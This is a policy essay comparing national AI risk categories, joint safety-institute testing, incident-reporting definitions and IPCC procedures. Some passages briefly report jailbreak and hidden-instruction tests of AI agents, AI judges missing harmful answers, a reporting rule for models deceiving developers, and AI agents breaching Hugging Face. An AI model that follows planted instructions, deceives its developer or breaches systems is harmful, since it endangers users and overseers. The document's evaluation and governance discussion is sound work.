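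The department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. These controls can apply even inside the United States, because giving a foreign national access to controlled technology there can count as a "deemed export". An online service would have to know every user's nationality to block only foreigners, which probably explains why an order about foreigners also cut off Americans. Greenberg Traurig advises AI companies to consider whether they need to check users' nationality.

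The department withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick cited an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models, in a statement that Fox Business quoted in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Diversion means that controlled technology reaches people who should not have it. Bove (2026) called the result "a fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

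The word "now" in Lutnick's statement suggests that the risk had changed, perhaps because Anthropic had improved its safeguards. The statement does not identify the finding that would have kept the models off the market or the one that let them return, so other governments cannot tell whether the decision followed the evidence.

OpenAI also limited a release. On 26 June it gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public, and said the government had asked it to. The government approved a broad launch on 8 July, according to an Axios report cited in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The Center, a liberal think tank, argues that the "voluntary" framework is voluntary in name only, since companies have seen what happened to Anthropic. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation reached a similar conclusion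 in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

The main counterargument is that, as the law and policy website Just Security points out, the government could not lawfully impose a licensing scheme without authority from an existing statute or a new law from Congress. Just Security expects courts to block any attempt without that authority. But export controls do rest on a statute, so the government can use them to stop a release without calling the process licensing, though a request was enough in OpenAI's case in June. Whether other companies now need permission in practice depends partly on a framework that is not public.

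The Center for American Progress also worries about favouritism. The Defense Department had been in a legal and political fight with Anthropic since February, which gave the company's supporters reason to suspect retaliation. The Center accepts that another administration might have taken the same action against Mythos for legitimate reasons. Any decision about a single company can raise this suspicion, and published criteria are the simplest protection against it.

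### Britain and China

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, which the government set up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Developers give it access by agreement, sometimes before release, and it publishes some of its results. No British statute sets a compute limit or creates a legal tier for frontier models. The government has instead proposed an international agreement, the Manchester Compact.

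If the institute found that the middle model in the table could break into hospital networks, the finding would create no new duty for the developer. The government could ask the company for stronger safeguards and warn hospitals to fix their software. This system can respond to any danger the testers find, including one that no legislator anticipated. But it depends on the company's goodwill, which is least reliable when the results are bad enough to delay a profitable product.

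China recognises extreme risks from AI but has no separate legal category for the models that might cause them. Its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 covers the use of AI to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and the possibility that humans lose control of AI. The framework's five risk levels could cover these risks, but the framework is voluntary and has no compute threshold or test result that would place a model in the highest level.

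China requires regulators to assess many generative AI services before they reach the public. The requirement covers services that could influence public opinion, which companies must also register. Because China's binding rules focus on political content, a model could pass by avoiding forbidden subjects, even if nobody had thoroughly tested whether it could help an amateur make a pathogen. China already has the power to hold back a dangerous model, so it could add such tests more easily than a country with no approval process.

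### What other governments can learn from each method

Suppose Kenya's government wants to know whether a model on sale in Nairobi deserves special attention. It can apply the EU's threshold itself if it knows the model's training compute, but developers of leading models often keep that figure private. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish and update a list of systemic-risk models, so Kenya could use the EU's classification without access to the developer's records. The government would learn that the model is probably among the more capable ones, but not which dangers to prepare for.

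Kenya could learn more from California's documents. Large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, along with the results and how far outside evaluators were involved. Kenyan officials could compare several companies' thresholds and ask why one company considers a given level of biological knowledge dangerous and another does not. They would need to read the summaries critically, because developers write them and can remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, though they must generally describe what they removed and why.

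British test results are more useful for judging the hazard itself. If the AI Security Institute reports that a model can take over a simulated company network, that finding matters wherever companies run similar networks. Britain has no category for Kenya to copy, but Kenya does not need one to use the finding. It can add its own information about exposure and vulnerability, as in the six steps from a finding to a legal category.

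A secret American designation gives Kenya much less usable information. The withdrawal of Fable 5 was a warning that officials in Washington saw a serious problem, but a hospital in Nairobi could not learn from it which software to fix. The American government might share more with its allies in private. But nobody outside the framework knows whether it stops companies from sharing the models themselves with foreign governments, a question Conner (2026) raises in *The Many Open Questions*. If it does, the British institute could lose early access to the models it most needs to test.

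The United States could release more information without helping attackers. For example, it could announce that a model had broken into eight of ten simulated hospital networks and that six successes were enough for designation, while keeping the networks and the methods secret. Other governments could then decide whether they would have set the threshold at six, and their hospitals would know they needed better defences.

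## How evidence passes between countries with different categories

Officials draw on the international reports on AI risk when they write national rules, and the scientists who write those reports depend on what national testers and regulators find. Legal categories distort the evidence that countries supply to the reports more than the evidence they take from them, because the categories often determine which events a country records.

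### Traces of the international reports in national rules

An international report's influence on a law is easy to overstate. A citation shows that the drafters knew of the report. If the law and the report use the same categories, the drafters may have borrowed them from the report, or both documents may draw on an earlier source. Proving influence would take further evidence, such as a draft that changed after a finding came out and a drafter's explanation of the change.

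The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a difficult case. Companies can follow the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The title page of its chapter on models with systemic risk lists Yoshua Bengio as chair of a working group and Daniel Privitera as one of the group's vice-chairs. Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, and Privitera was lead writer of its first edition, but the chapter never mentions the report.

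The categories are similar, though. Companies that sign the code must assess four risks, each with a close counterpart in the safety report: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. But the chapter attributes its list partly to "international approaches" mentioned in the AI Act, which the European Parliament approved in March 2024, two months before even the interim safety report came out. The Act named weapons, hacking and loss of control. The code's drafters may have learned a lot from the safety report about how to assess these risks, but they did not need it to decide which ones to include.

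The code also requires developers to consider future evidence in their risk assessments. Its full text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers relevant information from the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, and from other initiatives that the office has endorsed for this purpose. It gives the international network of AI safety institutes as an example. Suppose the network found that AI agents often leaked bank details when users wrote in Farsi. If the AI Office had endorsed the network as a source, an American company that had signed the code would have to take the finding into account, without anyone needing to amend a law or agree on a new category.

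California's SB 53 has a clearer but indirect link to the *International AI Safety Report*. The law's opening findings refer to a working group on frontier models that Governor Gavin Newsom convened. The group's report, published in June 2025, cites the safety report and repeats its division of risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects. One of the group's lead writers, Rishi Bommasani, had also written for the safety report.

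The working group favoured transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, and SB 53 provides for all three, which is good evidence that the group influenced the law. The safety report's influence is less direct. Instead of the report's three categories of risk, SB 53 has a single category of catastrophic risk, which omits gradual effects on jobs and personal autonomy. The law's numerical thresholds do not come from the report either.

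There is less evidence of influence in China. The government-backed AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 separates risks in the technology itself, risks in its applications, and wider effects that follow from those applications. These correspond only loosely to the international categories of malfunctions, misuse and systemic risks. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a framework that matches more closely. It groups risks into misuse, loss of control, accidents and systemic risks. But it is not binding, so it does not show that Beijing has adopted the international categories.

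*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) says that participants in a July 2026 policy dialogue saw international forums converging on the same AI risks and gave the two international reports part of the credit. The participants were anonymous and gave only impressions, but their view fits the European and Californian evidence. The reports seem to have helped governments agree on which risks to worry about, but have had much less visible effect on where governments set legal boundaries.

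### Joint testing by national institutes

Ten members test AI models together through a network founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*, the members confirmed a new focus on measurement after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, along with a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

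The network has published three joint exercises. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot in November 2024. An exercise on languages, with some cybersecurity testing, followed in February 2025, and one on AI agents in July 2025. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no later published exercise. The table compares the language exercise with the part of the agent exercise that covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information.

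| | Languages, February 2025 | Fraud and leaks by agents, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | Two open-weight models | One closed-weight model, one open-weight |
| Languages | Ten | Nine |
| Test items per language | Up to 699 prompts | 156 tasks |
| Average pass rate, by human judgement | 85.1% and 73.7% | About 46% and 23% |
| Disagreement between AI judges and people | Up to 18.9%, depending on language | 15–36% for one judge, 23–41% for the other |

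The pass rates in the two columns are not directly comparable, because the models, tasks and risks all differed.

For the language exercise, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) reports that Singapore ran the tests in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. Japan and Australia also ran the Japanese and Mandarin tests independently. Both people and another AI model assessed the answers in each language.

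Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, including in widely used languages such as Mandarin and Japanese. They were weakest against jailbreaking. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of the jailbreaking prompts acceptably. But privacy safeguards were weaker in English than in the other languages.

The AI judge often failed to flag answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. In one example, a user who had a lock of a named man's hair asked about using it for a DNA test. The model explained that the hair needed its root and proper storage, and recommended legal advice. The AI judge accepted this answer because of the warnings, while the human judge rejected it because the details made the test easier to carry out. A country that relied on AI judges would therefore rate the model as safer than a country that used human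 judges would, even if both had the same transcripts.

National law affected the results too. Canada's institute judged the Cantonese answers by the laws and culture that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help a user infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. But Canadian copyright in Eliot's work expired in 2016, so copying the poem was no longer an infringement there. In Britain, where copyright lasts for 70 years after an author's death, the poem is still protected. Testers in the two countries could therefore correctly give the same answer opposite marks.

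The agent exercise covered Hindi for the first time and left out Cantonese and Malay. Some tasks were openly criminal, while others were harmless requests with a malicious instruction hidden in a file or website. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore again ran the main tests. English had a slightly higher pass rate overall, but results showed no consistent pattern across languages, risks and models.

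An agent could score low because it helped a criminal, refused a harmless task, or was unable to use its tools, so a low score did not always mean that it was dangerous. An agent could also seem safe because it was incompetent. One model protected sensitive information better in Farsi than in English, and Canadian evaluators suspected that it was worse at following malicious instructions in Farsi. They expected models to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable in it. A government that assumed the current score would remain an accurate measure of Farsi speakers' safety could be badly wrong within a year.

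Britain led a separate set of cybersecurity tests. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran them, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). Running them gave a regulator first-hand experience of how much a test result depends on its setup. Seah and colleagues found signs of faults in the test environment, such as missing files and timeouts, in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. In one task, the instructions gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which spoiled four of ten attempts.

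All this limits what a legislator can conclude from the figures. The sample was small, so a 2-point difference in pass rate represents only about three tasks, and the fraud and leak tests ran each combination of model and language only once. The organisers were more interested in improving their methods than in ranking models or languages. The network's first best-practice guidance, completed in 2026, covers how to choose benchmarks, settings and scoring criteria so that results are comparable (AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026)). France's institute recommends that evaluators first establish which decision a test will inform and which result would change it. A joint test planned this way could be much more useful to governments with different thresholds.

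Some of this experience already reaches the international assessments through people such as Qinghua Lu, an Australian contributor to both exercises who is also a member of the UN panel. The joint results qualify the panel's finding that models are less safe in languages with little training data, because the pattern was modest in ordinary conversation and inconsistent among agents.

The network is not neutral, however. The American institute, CAISI, promised to advocate for both rigorous measurement and "U.S. interests" in the network's discussions (NIST, 2026). China is not a member, and Tanner and colleagues report that a Chinese research academy launched its own initiative in July 2026 to pool evaluation methods and resources. If the two groups adopt different methods, governments may struggle to tell whether differences in results come from the models or the tests.

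### How categories change the count

Reports of accidents are harder to compare than test results, because nobody can rerun an accident. Suppose countries D and E each have 100 events involving AI in a year: 12 that injure someone, 28 near misses, and 60 minor faults. D counts only injuries and reports 12 incidents. E also counts near misses and reports 40.

E's total includes near misses and D's does not, so it would be wrong to conclude from the totals that AI was more than three times as dangerous in E. It would also be wrong to conclude that D had the more serious problem because all of its reported incidents involved injuries, compared with 30% of E's. Adding the figures together would not help, because the total of 52 combines injuries from both countries with near misses from only one.

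The definitions also distort trends. If D adopted E's definition the following year, its total would jump from 12 to 40 even if nothing had become more dangerous. If near misses doubled to 56 in both countries while injuries stayed the same, E's total would rise to 68, giving it a chance to fix the problem before more people got hurt. D's total would not change, so D would not know about the problem.

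Anyone can convert E's figures to D's definition by leaving out the near misses, as long as E labels them, but the reverse is impossible because D never recorded its near misses. Countries that want to share data should therefore collect more than they need for their own laws and label each type of event separately.

Risk categories can hide events in the same way. If D requires incident reports only for high-risk AI and hiring software is not on its high-risk list, D may have no official reports of unfair rejections, however many occur. Its government could then cite the lack of reports as a reason to keep hiring software off the list.

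Existing definitions differ enough to cause these problems. The table applies three of them to the same events. A model's "weights" are the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone who copies them can run it.

| Event | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | OECD definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model's involvement leads to one death | Report within 10 days | Report if the death results from unauthorised access to the weights or loss of control | AI incident |
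| Thieves copy a model's weights, but nobody is hurt | Report within 5 days | No report on this ground | Unclear; may count as harm to property |
| A model seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure | Report within 2 days | Report if the harm is catastrophic, or if loss of control injures someone | AI incident |
| A near miss | No separate report, but related patterns go into reports of serious incidents | Report if a model deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk | AI hazard |

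In the summer of 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face. The breach appears to fit the EU code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches, which includes cyberattacks. In California it would probably count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in the way described in the last row, because nobody is known to have been physically hurt. A researcher relying on Californian reports alone might never learn of a similar but less publicized breach at another company.

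### Common definitions and matching tables

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, published common definitions in 2024. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, for example to people's health, their rights, property or critical infrastructure. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. Under these definitions, E would report 12 incidents and at least 28 hazards, and anyone could see that it had as many injuries as D.

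The OECD followed this in 2025 with a common reporting framework of 29 criteria. Only seven are mandatory, which makes the framework practical for a small regulator. It is the most promising current remedy because it separates harm from near misses without requiring countries to attach the same legal duties to either, but governments do not have to use it. The OECD also monitors incidents through news coverage, which helps where official reports are missing but leaves out events that no journalist heard about. In its contribution to the UN's Global Dialogue, the OECD (2026) offered to help make national approaches compatible.

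California and New York have gone further by writing similar definitions into law. New York's March 2026 amendments brought its rules on serious incidents close to California's. New York still gives companies 72 hours to report, while California normally gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Different deadlines matter in an emergency, but they do not affect annual totals if both states count the same events. From 2027, California must also publish an anonymized annual summary of the reports it receives. Foreign governments will be able to use this summary, but its definition of an incident will exclude many they would want to know about.

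The G7's Hiroshima reporting framework collects information about companies' practices rather than individual accidents. Companies voluntarily answer a common set of questions about how they identify and manage AI risks, and the OECD publishes their answers. A regulator in Japan or Brazil can use them to compare how two developers test for the same danger. However, companies describe their own practices, and a firm with a poor record can decline to take part.

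The G7 updated the framework in May 2026, around a meeting of digital ministers. At their summit the following month, leaders discussed sharing information about incidents, but Tanner and colleagues point out that the leaders' texts did not mention the framework. The framework would be much more useful if the companies also reported near misses in the OECD's terms, since a description of a good safety process reveals little about how often it fails.

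Governments and researchers also produce tables, often called crosswalks, that match the terms in one framework to those in another. Singapore and the US standards agency NIST published one for their voluntary AI frameworks in 2023. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, takes a related approach for companies. It combines material from the EU code and SB 53 in a single document for an imaginary developer. A real developer could save time by organising its evidence this way, and regulators in both places could more easily compare what they received.

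These tables can mislead when similar terms have different meanings. A model's hacking ability is a hazard in risk science, but the OECD uses the word only for events. The nearest equivalent to the OECD's "hazard" in the EU code is a "near miss", in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. The two are not identical, because researchers who find a dangerous flaw before anyone has used it may have found an OECD hazard but not a near miss. A good matching table would mark such pairs as partial matches and give an example that fits only one of them.

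### Secrecy, access and expertise

Better definitions will not help if governments cannot see the evidence. Developers that follow the EU code send the AI Office a detailed report on each model, including test results and at least five random examples from every relevant evaluation. They publish only a summary, and only when needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. Officials in Brussels may therefore know exactly how a model failed a test, while their counterparts in Nairobi know only that its developer considers the risk acceptable. The experts who led the chapter's drafting urged the AI Office to use its knowledge much more actively in international forums, while protecting trade secrets and security.

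The United States has a similar problem within its own government. CAISI has agreements to evaluate models from five major developers, but Tanner and colleagues could not tell whether this work would connect to the classified process that the June 2026 executive order created for identifying frontier models. If it does not, American evaluators could end up with two separate bodies of evidence on the same model.

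Some secrecy is necessary. Canada's institute favours as much transparency as possible, but would withhold details such as weapons-related test data and methods for defeating safeguards, according to AISI. The joint exercises withheld more. The language report names the two models as Mistral Large and Gemma 2 but does not identify which scores belong to which. A Kenyan regulator can learn that the models differed by up to 31 percentage points in Kiswahili in some categories of harm, but not which one is safer. The organisers understandably wanted to improve testing without ranking products, but publishing the names next to the scores would have given an attacker little help.

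Countries that take part in joint tests do not necessarily learn how to run their own. Adan and colleagues examined every member's role in all three exercises and found that the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya wrote ten tasks for the agent exercise on fraud such as phishing and impersonation, but there is no record of it running a model in any of the exercises. There is no record of Canada running one either, so national income cannot fully explain this. The records do not show whether either country wanted a larger role.

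In the agent exercise, AI judges disagreed with people most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India has no institute in the network, and Kenya did not control the scoring system. Adan and colleagues do not claim that this division of work caused the errors, but it left the people best able to notice mistakes in these languages with little power to change the scoring system.

Adan and colleagues also studied 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025, all of which depended on temporary resources such as grants or free computing credits. Such resources are enough for a single study, but a regulator also needs to repeat the test when a developer updates its model. A lack of powerful hardware was not always the main obstacle. One study of fetal ultrasound scans from five African countries ran on a single consumer-grade graphics chip, yet no African institution designed the evaluation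 or did the analysis.

Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant in a joint test have direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work. This would take longer to coordinate, and some institutes would need help at first. Those institutes could start by repeating the tests in a single language, as Japan and Australia did.

The EU code could also provide access. Signatories must usually give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. They generally cannot delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. Independent evaluators do not have to be European, so a Kenyan university could apply. But the developer sets the selection criteria, and requiring a long record of testing frontier models would exclude evaluators from most of the countries that have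 never had the chance to build one.

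## Climate and biodiversity: common findings, national commitments

Governments have combined shared science with national commitments for much longer on climate change than on AI. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. Like the two AI assessments, it reviews existing research and does none of its own. But governments have a formal role at almost every stage of its work, including a say over each sentence of its summaries.

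### How the IPCC and IPBES work

An IPCC report begins when experts meet to draft an outline. Governments then decide whether to go ahead, and agree on the scope, outline, timetable and budget. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, but a bureau of climate experts, elected by the governments, chooses among the nominees.

Outside experts review the first draft of an IPCC report, and governments and experts review the second. The IPCC later publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies, so anyone can see how the authors answered a government's objection. Assessment reports involve 782 authors, 66,000 articles and almost 200,000 review comments, according to *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency*.

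Government delegates then meet to approve the summary for policymakers and accept the chapters, which are different procedures under the IPCC's rules (IPCC, 2013). They approve the summary line by line, consulting the authors to make sure that it still agrees with the chapters. They accept the chapters as a whole, which means that they find them "comprehensive, objective and balanced" (IPCC, 2024). A government can therefore press for changes to the summary but has little power over the chapters, where later edits only keep them consistent with the summary.

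Approval requires consensus, so a single government can block a sentence. If delegates cannot agree on a passage, they can delete it.

The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), founded in 2012, is designed much like the IPCC. Hughes (2025), in *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel*, notes that it has been called the IPCC of biodiversity. Its member governments also help to define the questions, review drafts and approve summaries. But many of its assessments cover a single subject, such as pollinators or invasive species, and its cycle takes about three years instead of the IPCC's six or seven. IPBES also deliberately uses the knowledge of indigenous peoples and local communities, who may have observed a forest for generations before scientists studied it.

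### From degrees of warming to national pledges

The IPCC describes what is likely to happen at different levels of warming. In a 2018 report, for example, it projected that coral reefs would decline by a further 70–90% at 1.5 °C of warming and by more than 99% at 2 °C. The IPCC leaves governments to decide whether such losses are a tolerable risk.

In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments agreed to hold warming "well below 2 °C" above pre-industrial levels and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5 °C. The IPCC can estimate what such a goal requires. Its 2014 report on cutting emissions found that scenarios likely to keep warming below 2 °C involved global cuts of 40–70% between 2010 and 2050. Several developing countries wanted these numbers removed from the report's summary because they considered them prescriptive. The numbers stayed, but the summary did not divide the cuts between countries.

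Under the Paris Agreement, each country sets its own target, called a nationally determined contribution, in light of "different national circumstances". Countries must submit a new target every five years, and each target should go further than the last. The agreement does not legally bind countries to achieve their targets.

Suppose a rich country emits 60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and a poorer one emits 40 million, and that together they need to halve their emissions to 50 million. The rich country pledges to halve its own, to 30 million. The poorer one argues that it needs to grow first and pledges to stay at 40 million. Their pledges add up to 70 million tonnes, 20 million too many, although both governments accept the science and can cite national circumstances.

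Countries' climate pledges have fallen short of the Paris Agreement's common goal. The shortfall is easy to see because countries can convert their pledges into tonnes of emissions and add them up, and the agreement requires a review of collective progress every five years. The Bletchley Declaration has no comparable goal or review. National classifications of AI risk, such as the EU's high-risk category and Vietnam's list of 46 systems, can't be added up to show whether the world is doing enough about AI.

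### The dispute over income groups

In April 2014, delegates from 107 countries met in Berlin to approve the summary of the IPCC's report on cutting emissions. The draft divided countries into the World Bank's four income groups: low, lower-middle, upper-middle and high. According to *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics* (Pidcock, 2014), rich countries' emissions had begun to level off, while those of upper-middle-income countries were growing rapidly.

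Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014) is the fullest account of the argument that followed. The authors defended the income groups on scientific grounds, saying that researchers often used income to compare countries and that it influenced emissions more than any other indicator they had assessed. They also said that using four groups kept similar countries together and different ones apart.

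Opponents replied that the World Bank had not designed its categories for climate policy and that income did not "capture history". They also objected, reasonably, to grouping countries by their income at one point in time. If a country was poor in 1970 and upper-middle-income by 2010, all its emissions over those 40 years could count towards the upper-middle group.

Some countries preferred to divide the world into developed and developing countries, or into regions. The authors objected that this would hide the poorest countries, whose emissions remained low. They offered to keep four similar groups but use the word "income" only in a footnote on methods in that section. Other delegates suggested a footnote stating that the categories had no meaning outside the report. The delegates did not agree on either proposal, which suggests that the opponents worried less about the method than about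 how negotiators would use the results.

The co-chairs gave up after three days of talks. Delegates deleted the figures that used income groups and one that grouped countries by region, then the related text, and finally two references to the chapters containing the missing material. Saudi Arabia also submitted a note of "substantial reservation" about the income groups, which nine other countries reportedly joined, according to Inter Press Service's *IPCC Climate Report Calls for “Major Institutional Change”* (2014).

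The full report kept everything that delegates had cut from the summary. This limited the damage to the science, but few ministers or journalists read the chapters. Robert Stavins, one of the report's authors, said that a separate negotiation over the section on international cooperation removed almost 75% of its text. He called the result "a summary by policy-makers, not a summary for them".

### Why the categories caused so much trouble

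UN climate negotiators had long divided countries into developed and developing, and expected more of the developed ones. Rich countries wanted to end this division in the next climate agreement, due in Paris in 2015. Business Insider's *We're Probably Doomed On Climate* reported that Diego Pacheco, the head of Bolivia's delegation, feared that an IPCC report would help rich countries do this by sorting countries into four income groups.

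China and Chad, for example, were both developing countries in the climate talks, but the World Bank put China in the upper-middle-income group and Chad in the low-income one. Sorting the same emissions data into four groups instead of two would make it easier to argue that China should cut its emissions while Chad should not have to. The groups were meant only as a way to present data, but governments saw them as a possible first draft of their legal duties.

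Findings that did not single out countries had a better chance of approval. In Berlin, delegates agreed that fossil fuels and industrial processes had caused about 78% of the growth in emissions since 1970, although Saudi Arabia had objected to an earlier version of the sentence. The previous year, they had approved the idea of a carbon budget, a limit on the total carbon dioxide that humanity can emit if warming is to stay below a given level. China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil had opposed the references to cumulative emissions, and *Changing climate change* describes the budget as one of the most controversial topics at that meeting. But the IPCC did not divide the budget between countries.

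A factual statement could be as contentious as a category if it singled out particular countries. Germany wanted the Berlin summary to state that ten countries produced about 70% of carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry, but delegates could not agree to include this.

*The Global Politics of Scientific Consensus* (Hai, 2025) tested this pattern on 574 statements from six IPCC summaries. Countries' attitudes to the US-led world order, estimated from their UN votes, explained 48% of the variation in their positions at the IPCC, while their total emissions explained 13%. Hai concludes that the main conflict is between older and newer industrial powers over who should bear the cost of cutting emissions. UN votes also reflect many other disagreements, so they are only a rough measure of this conflict.

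Hai also found signs that large polluters argued with each other more when the science was more certain. They can all benefit from emphasising doubts while the science is uncertain, but once it is settled they have to argue about who should act. If AI follows the same pattern, better evidence on the dangers of frontier models could intensify disputes over which countries are responsible for those dangers.

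Several of the Berlin report's authors drew different lessons in three articles in *Science* that July. *Data Deleted From UN Climate Report Highlight Controversies* (Howard, 2014) quotes all three. David Victor, who wrote one with Reyer Gerlagh and Giovanni Baiocchi, said that bodies requiring consensus are "very bad at handling politically difficult topics". He doubted that earlier talks would have helped, because almost none of the 38,000 comments on the drafts had hinted at the dispute. However, at least one comment in the IPCC's published file had warned that the new income groups could mislead policymakers.

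Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha defended government approval in *Political implications of data presentation* (2014), arguing that it gives governments a sense of ownership that an ordinary technical report cannot. They also wanted scientists and officials to talk more and earlier.

Ottmar Edenhofer, a co-chair of the Berlin meeting, and Jan Minx compared scientists to mapmakers and policymakers to navigators. They wanted future reports to make room for different perspectives on policy. In PIK's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* (2014), Edenhofer said the real difficulty was that facts and values are entangled.

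Their approach could have produced a better summary, one that grouped the same emissions data separately by income, region and historical responsibility and so showed readers how much the results depended on the grouping. But delegates also deleted the regional figure, so they might have deleted these groupings too.

### Speed, approval and control in the AI assessments

The table compares the climate and biodiversity panels with the two AI assessments.

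| | IPCC | IPBES | UN AI panel | *International AI Safety Report* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of cycle | 6–7 years | About 3 years | 1 year, with briefs in between | About 1 year |
| Who sets the scope | Member governments | Member governments | The panel, within the General Assembly's mandate | The chair and writers, at governments' request |
| Government approval | Summary, line by line | Summary | None | None |
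| Who controls procedure | Member governments | Member governments | The panel's leaders | No treaty or UN resolution sets rules |
| Main evidence | Published research and public measurements | Published research, indigenous and local knowledge | Published research, including developers' tests | Published research and developers' tests; peer review not required |

A six-year cycle is tolerable for climate science because the planet warms by only one or two tenths of a degree in that time. AI changes much faster. The UN panel gives two rates at which the length of software tasks that AI systems can handle doubles. Even at the slower rate, systems could handle tasks more than 1,000 times as long after six years.

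The IPCC's two main reviews normally take at least 16 weeks in total, nearly a third of the UN AI panel's year, and authors still have to revise the text after each one. Governments can also delay the work by disagreeing about procedure. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reflections from the IPCC Plenary in Lima on the Road to COP30* describes how, after two years of negotiations, governments still had not agreed on a timeline for the next set of reports.

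Control over procedure gives governments influence over a report before it is written. At the IPCC and IPBES, a meeting of all member states decides the rules on conflicts of interest, the role of experts and the approval of reports. Oweke explains that the AI panel writes its own rules because governments could not agree on detailed principles for it. This lets the panel move quickly, but a government unhappy with its methods can say it never agreed to them.

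### What government approval is worth

Oweke argues that too much government involvement can damage a scientific body's credibility, while complete isolation can make its findings irrelevant. The IPCC offers evidence of both the benefits and drawbacks of government involvement.

Governments will find it hard to dismiss a summary that they have approved sentence by sentence. They also draw on its wording. Hai notes that the 2021 Glasgow Climate Pact paraphrases several statements from an IPCC summary. Approval can remove text, but Mach, Freeman and colleagues found that government review and approval generally made the summaries longer.

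Government involvement can weaken the text. During work on the IPCC's most recent full assessment, China proposed milder wording to replace a reference to phasing out fossil fuels, and Saudi Arabia and India wanted to remove the reference entirely. The final summary on cutting emissions used "phase-out" only once, about high-emission facilities. At the 2023 climate summit, the United Arab Emirates, which held the presidency, claimed there was "no science" behind demands to phase out fossil fuels. Hai argues that the missing wording helped the country make this claim. It could cite the omission as evidence, even though the omission resulted from governments' objections.

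Similar bargaining could have removed some of the UN AI panel's findings. Its figures for the American and Chinese shares of AI computing power are much like the rejected Berlin sentence about ten countries, and either government could have blocked them under IPCC rules. The panel's finding that hidden commands can hijack AI coding agents would probably have drawn fewer objections, since it does not single out a country.

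Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) suggested a compromise in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* while governments were still negotiating the panel's design. Independent experts would write an annual report, and a council of 40 states, elected by the General Assembly, would review it. Any council member could add a footnote recording its dissent, but changing the text would take a two-thirds majority. The council would try to approve the report by consensus and, if that failed, could approve it by a two-thirds majority.

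Two thirds of a 40-state council is 27 states, so the ten countries behind the Saudi note could not have deleted the income groups by themselves, even if all ten had been members. They could have explained in a footnote why they thought the groups were misleading, and readers would have had both the data and the objection.

The same 27 states could overrule the experts on a scientific finding, which is a serious flaw in the proposal. The IPCC at least requires its summaries to be consistent with the underlying chapters. Fourteen states could also block approval of the whole report. The more than 150 UN members outside the council would have no vote, so they might feel little more ownership than they do now.

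The General Assembly did not adopt this design. The UN panel could still borrow the footnotes without giving governments power over the text. It would lose some of the commitment governments make when they formally approve a report, but it could keep its annual schedule, and regulators would learn which governments disputed which findings. For a fast-moving technology, that seems better than line-by-line approval, particularly if the panel also published its drafts and its replies to comments, as the IPCC does.

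### Where the comparison breaks down

Carbon dioxide mixes throughout the atmosphere, so a tonne emitted in Texas warms Kenya as much as a tonne emitted in Nairobi. Scientists can measure its concentration from a mountain in Hawaii without needing permission from oil companies. The IPCC has also developed common methods for countries to calculate their emissions. Because governments in Berlin broadly agreed on the numbers, they could argue about how to group them.

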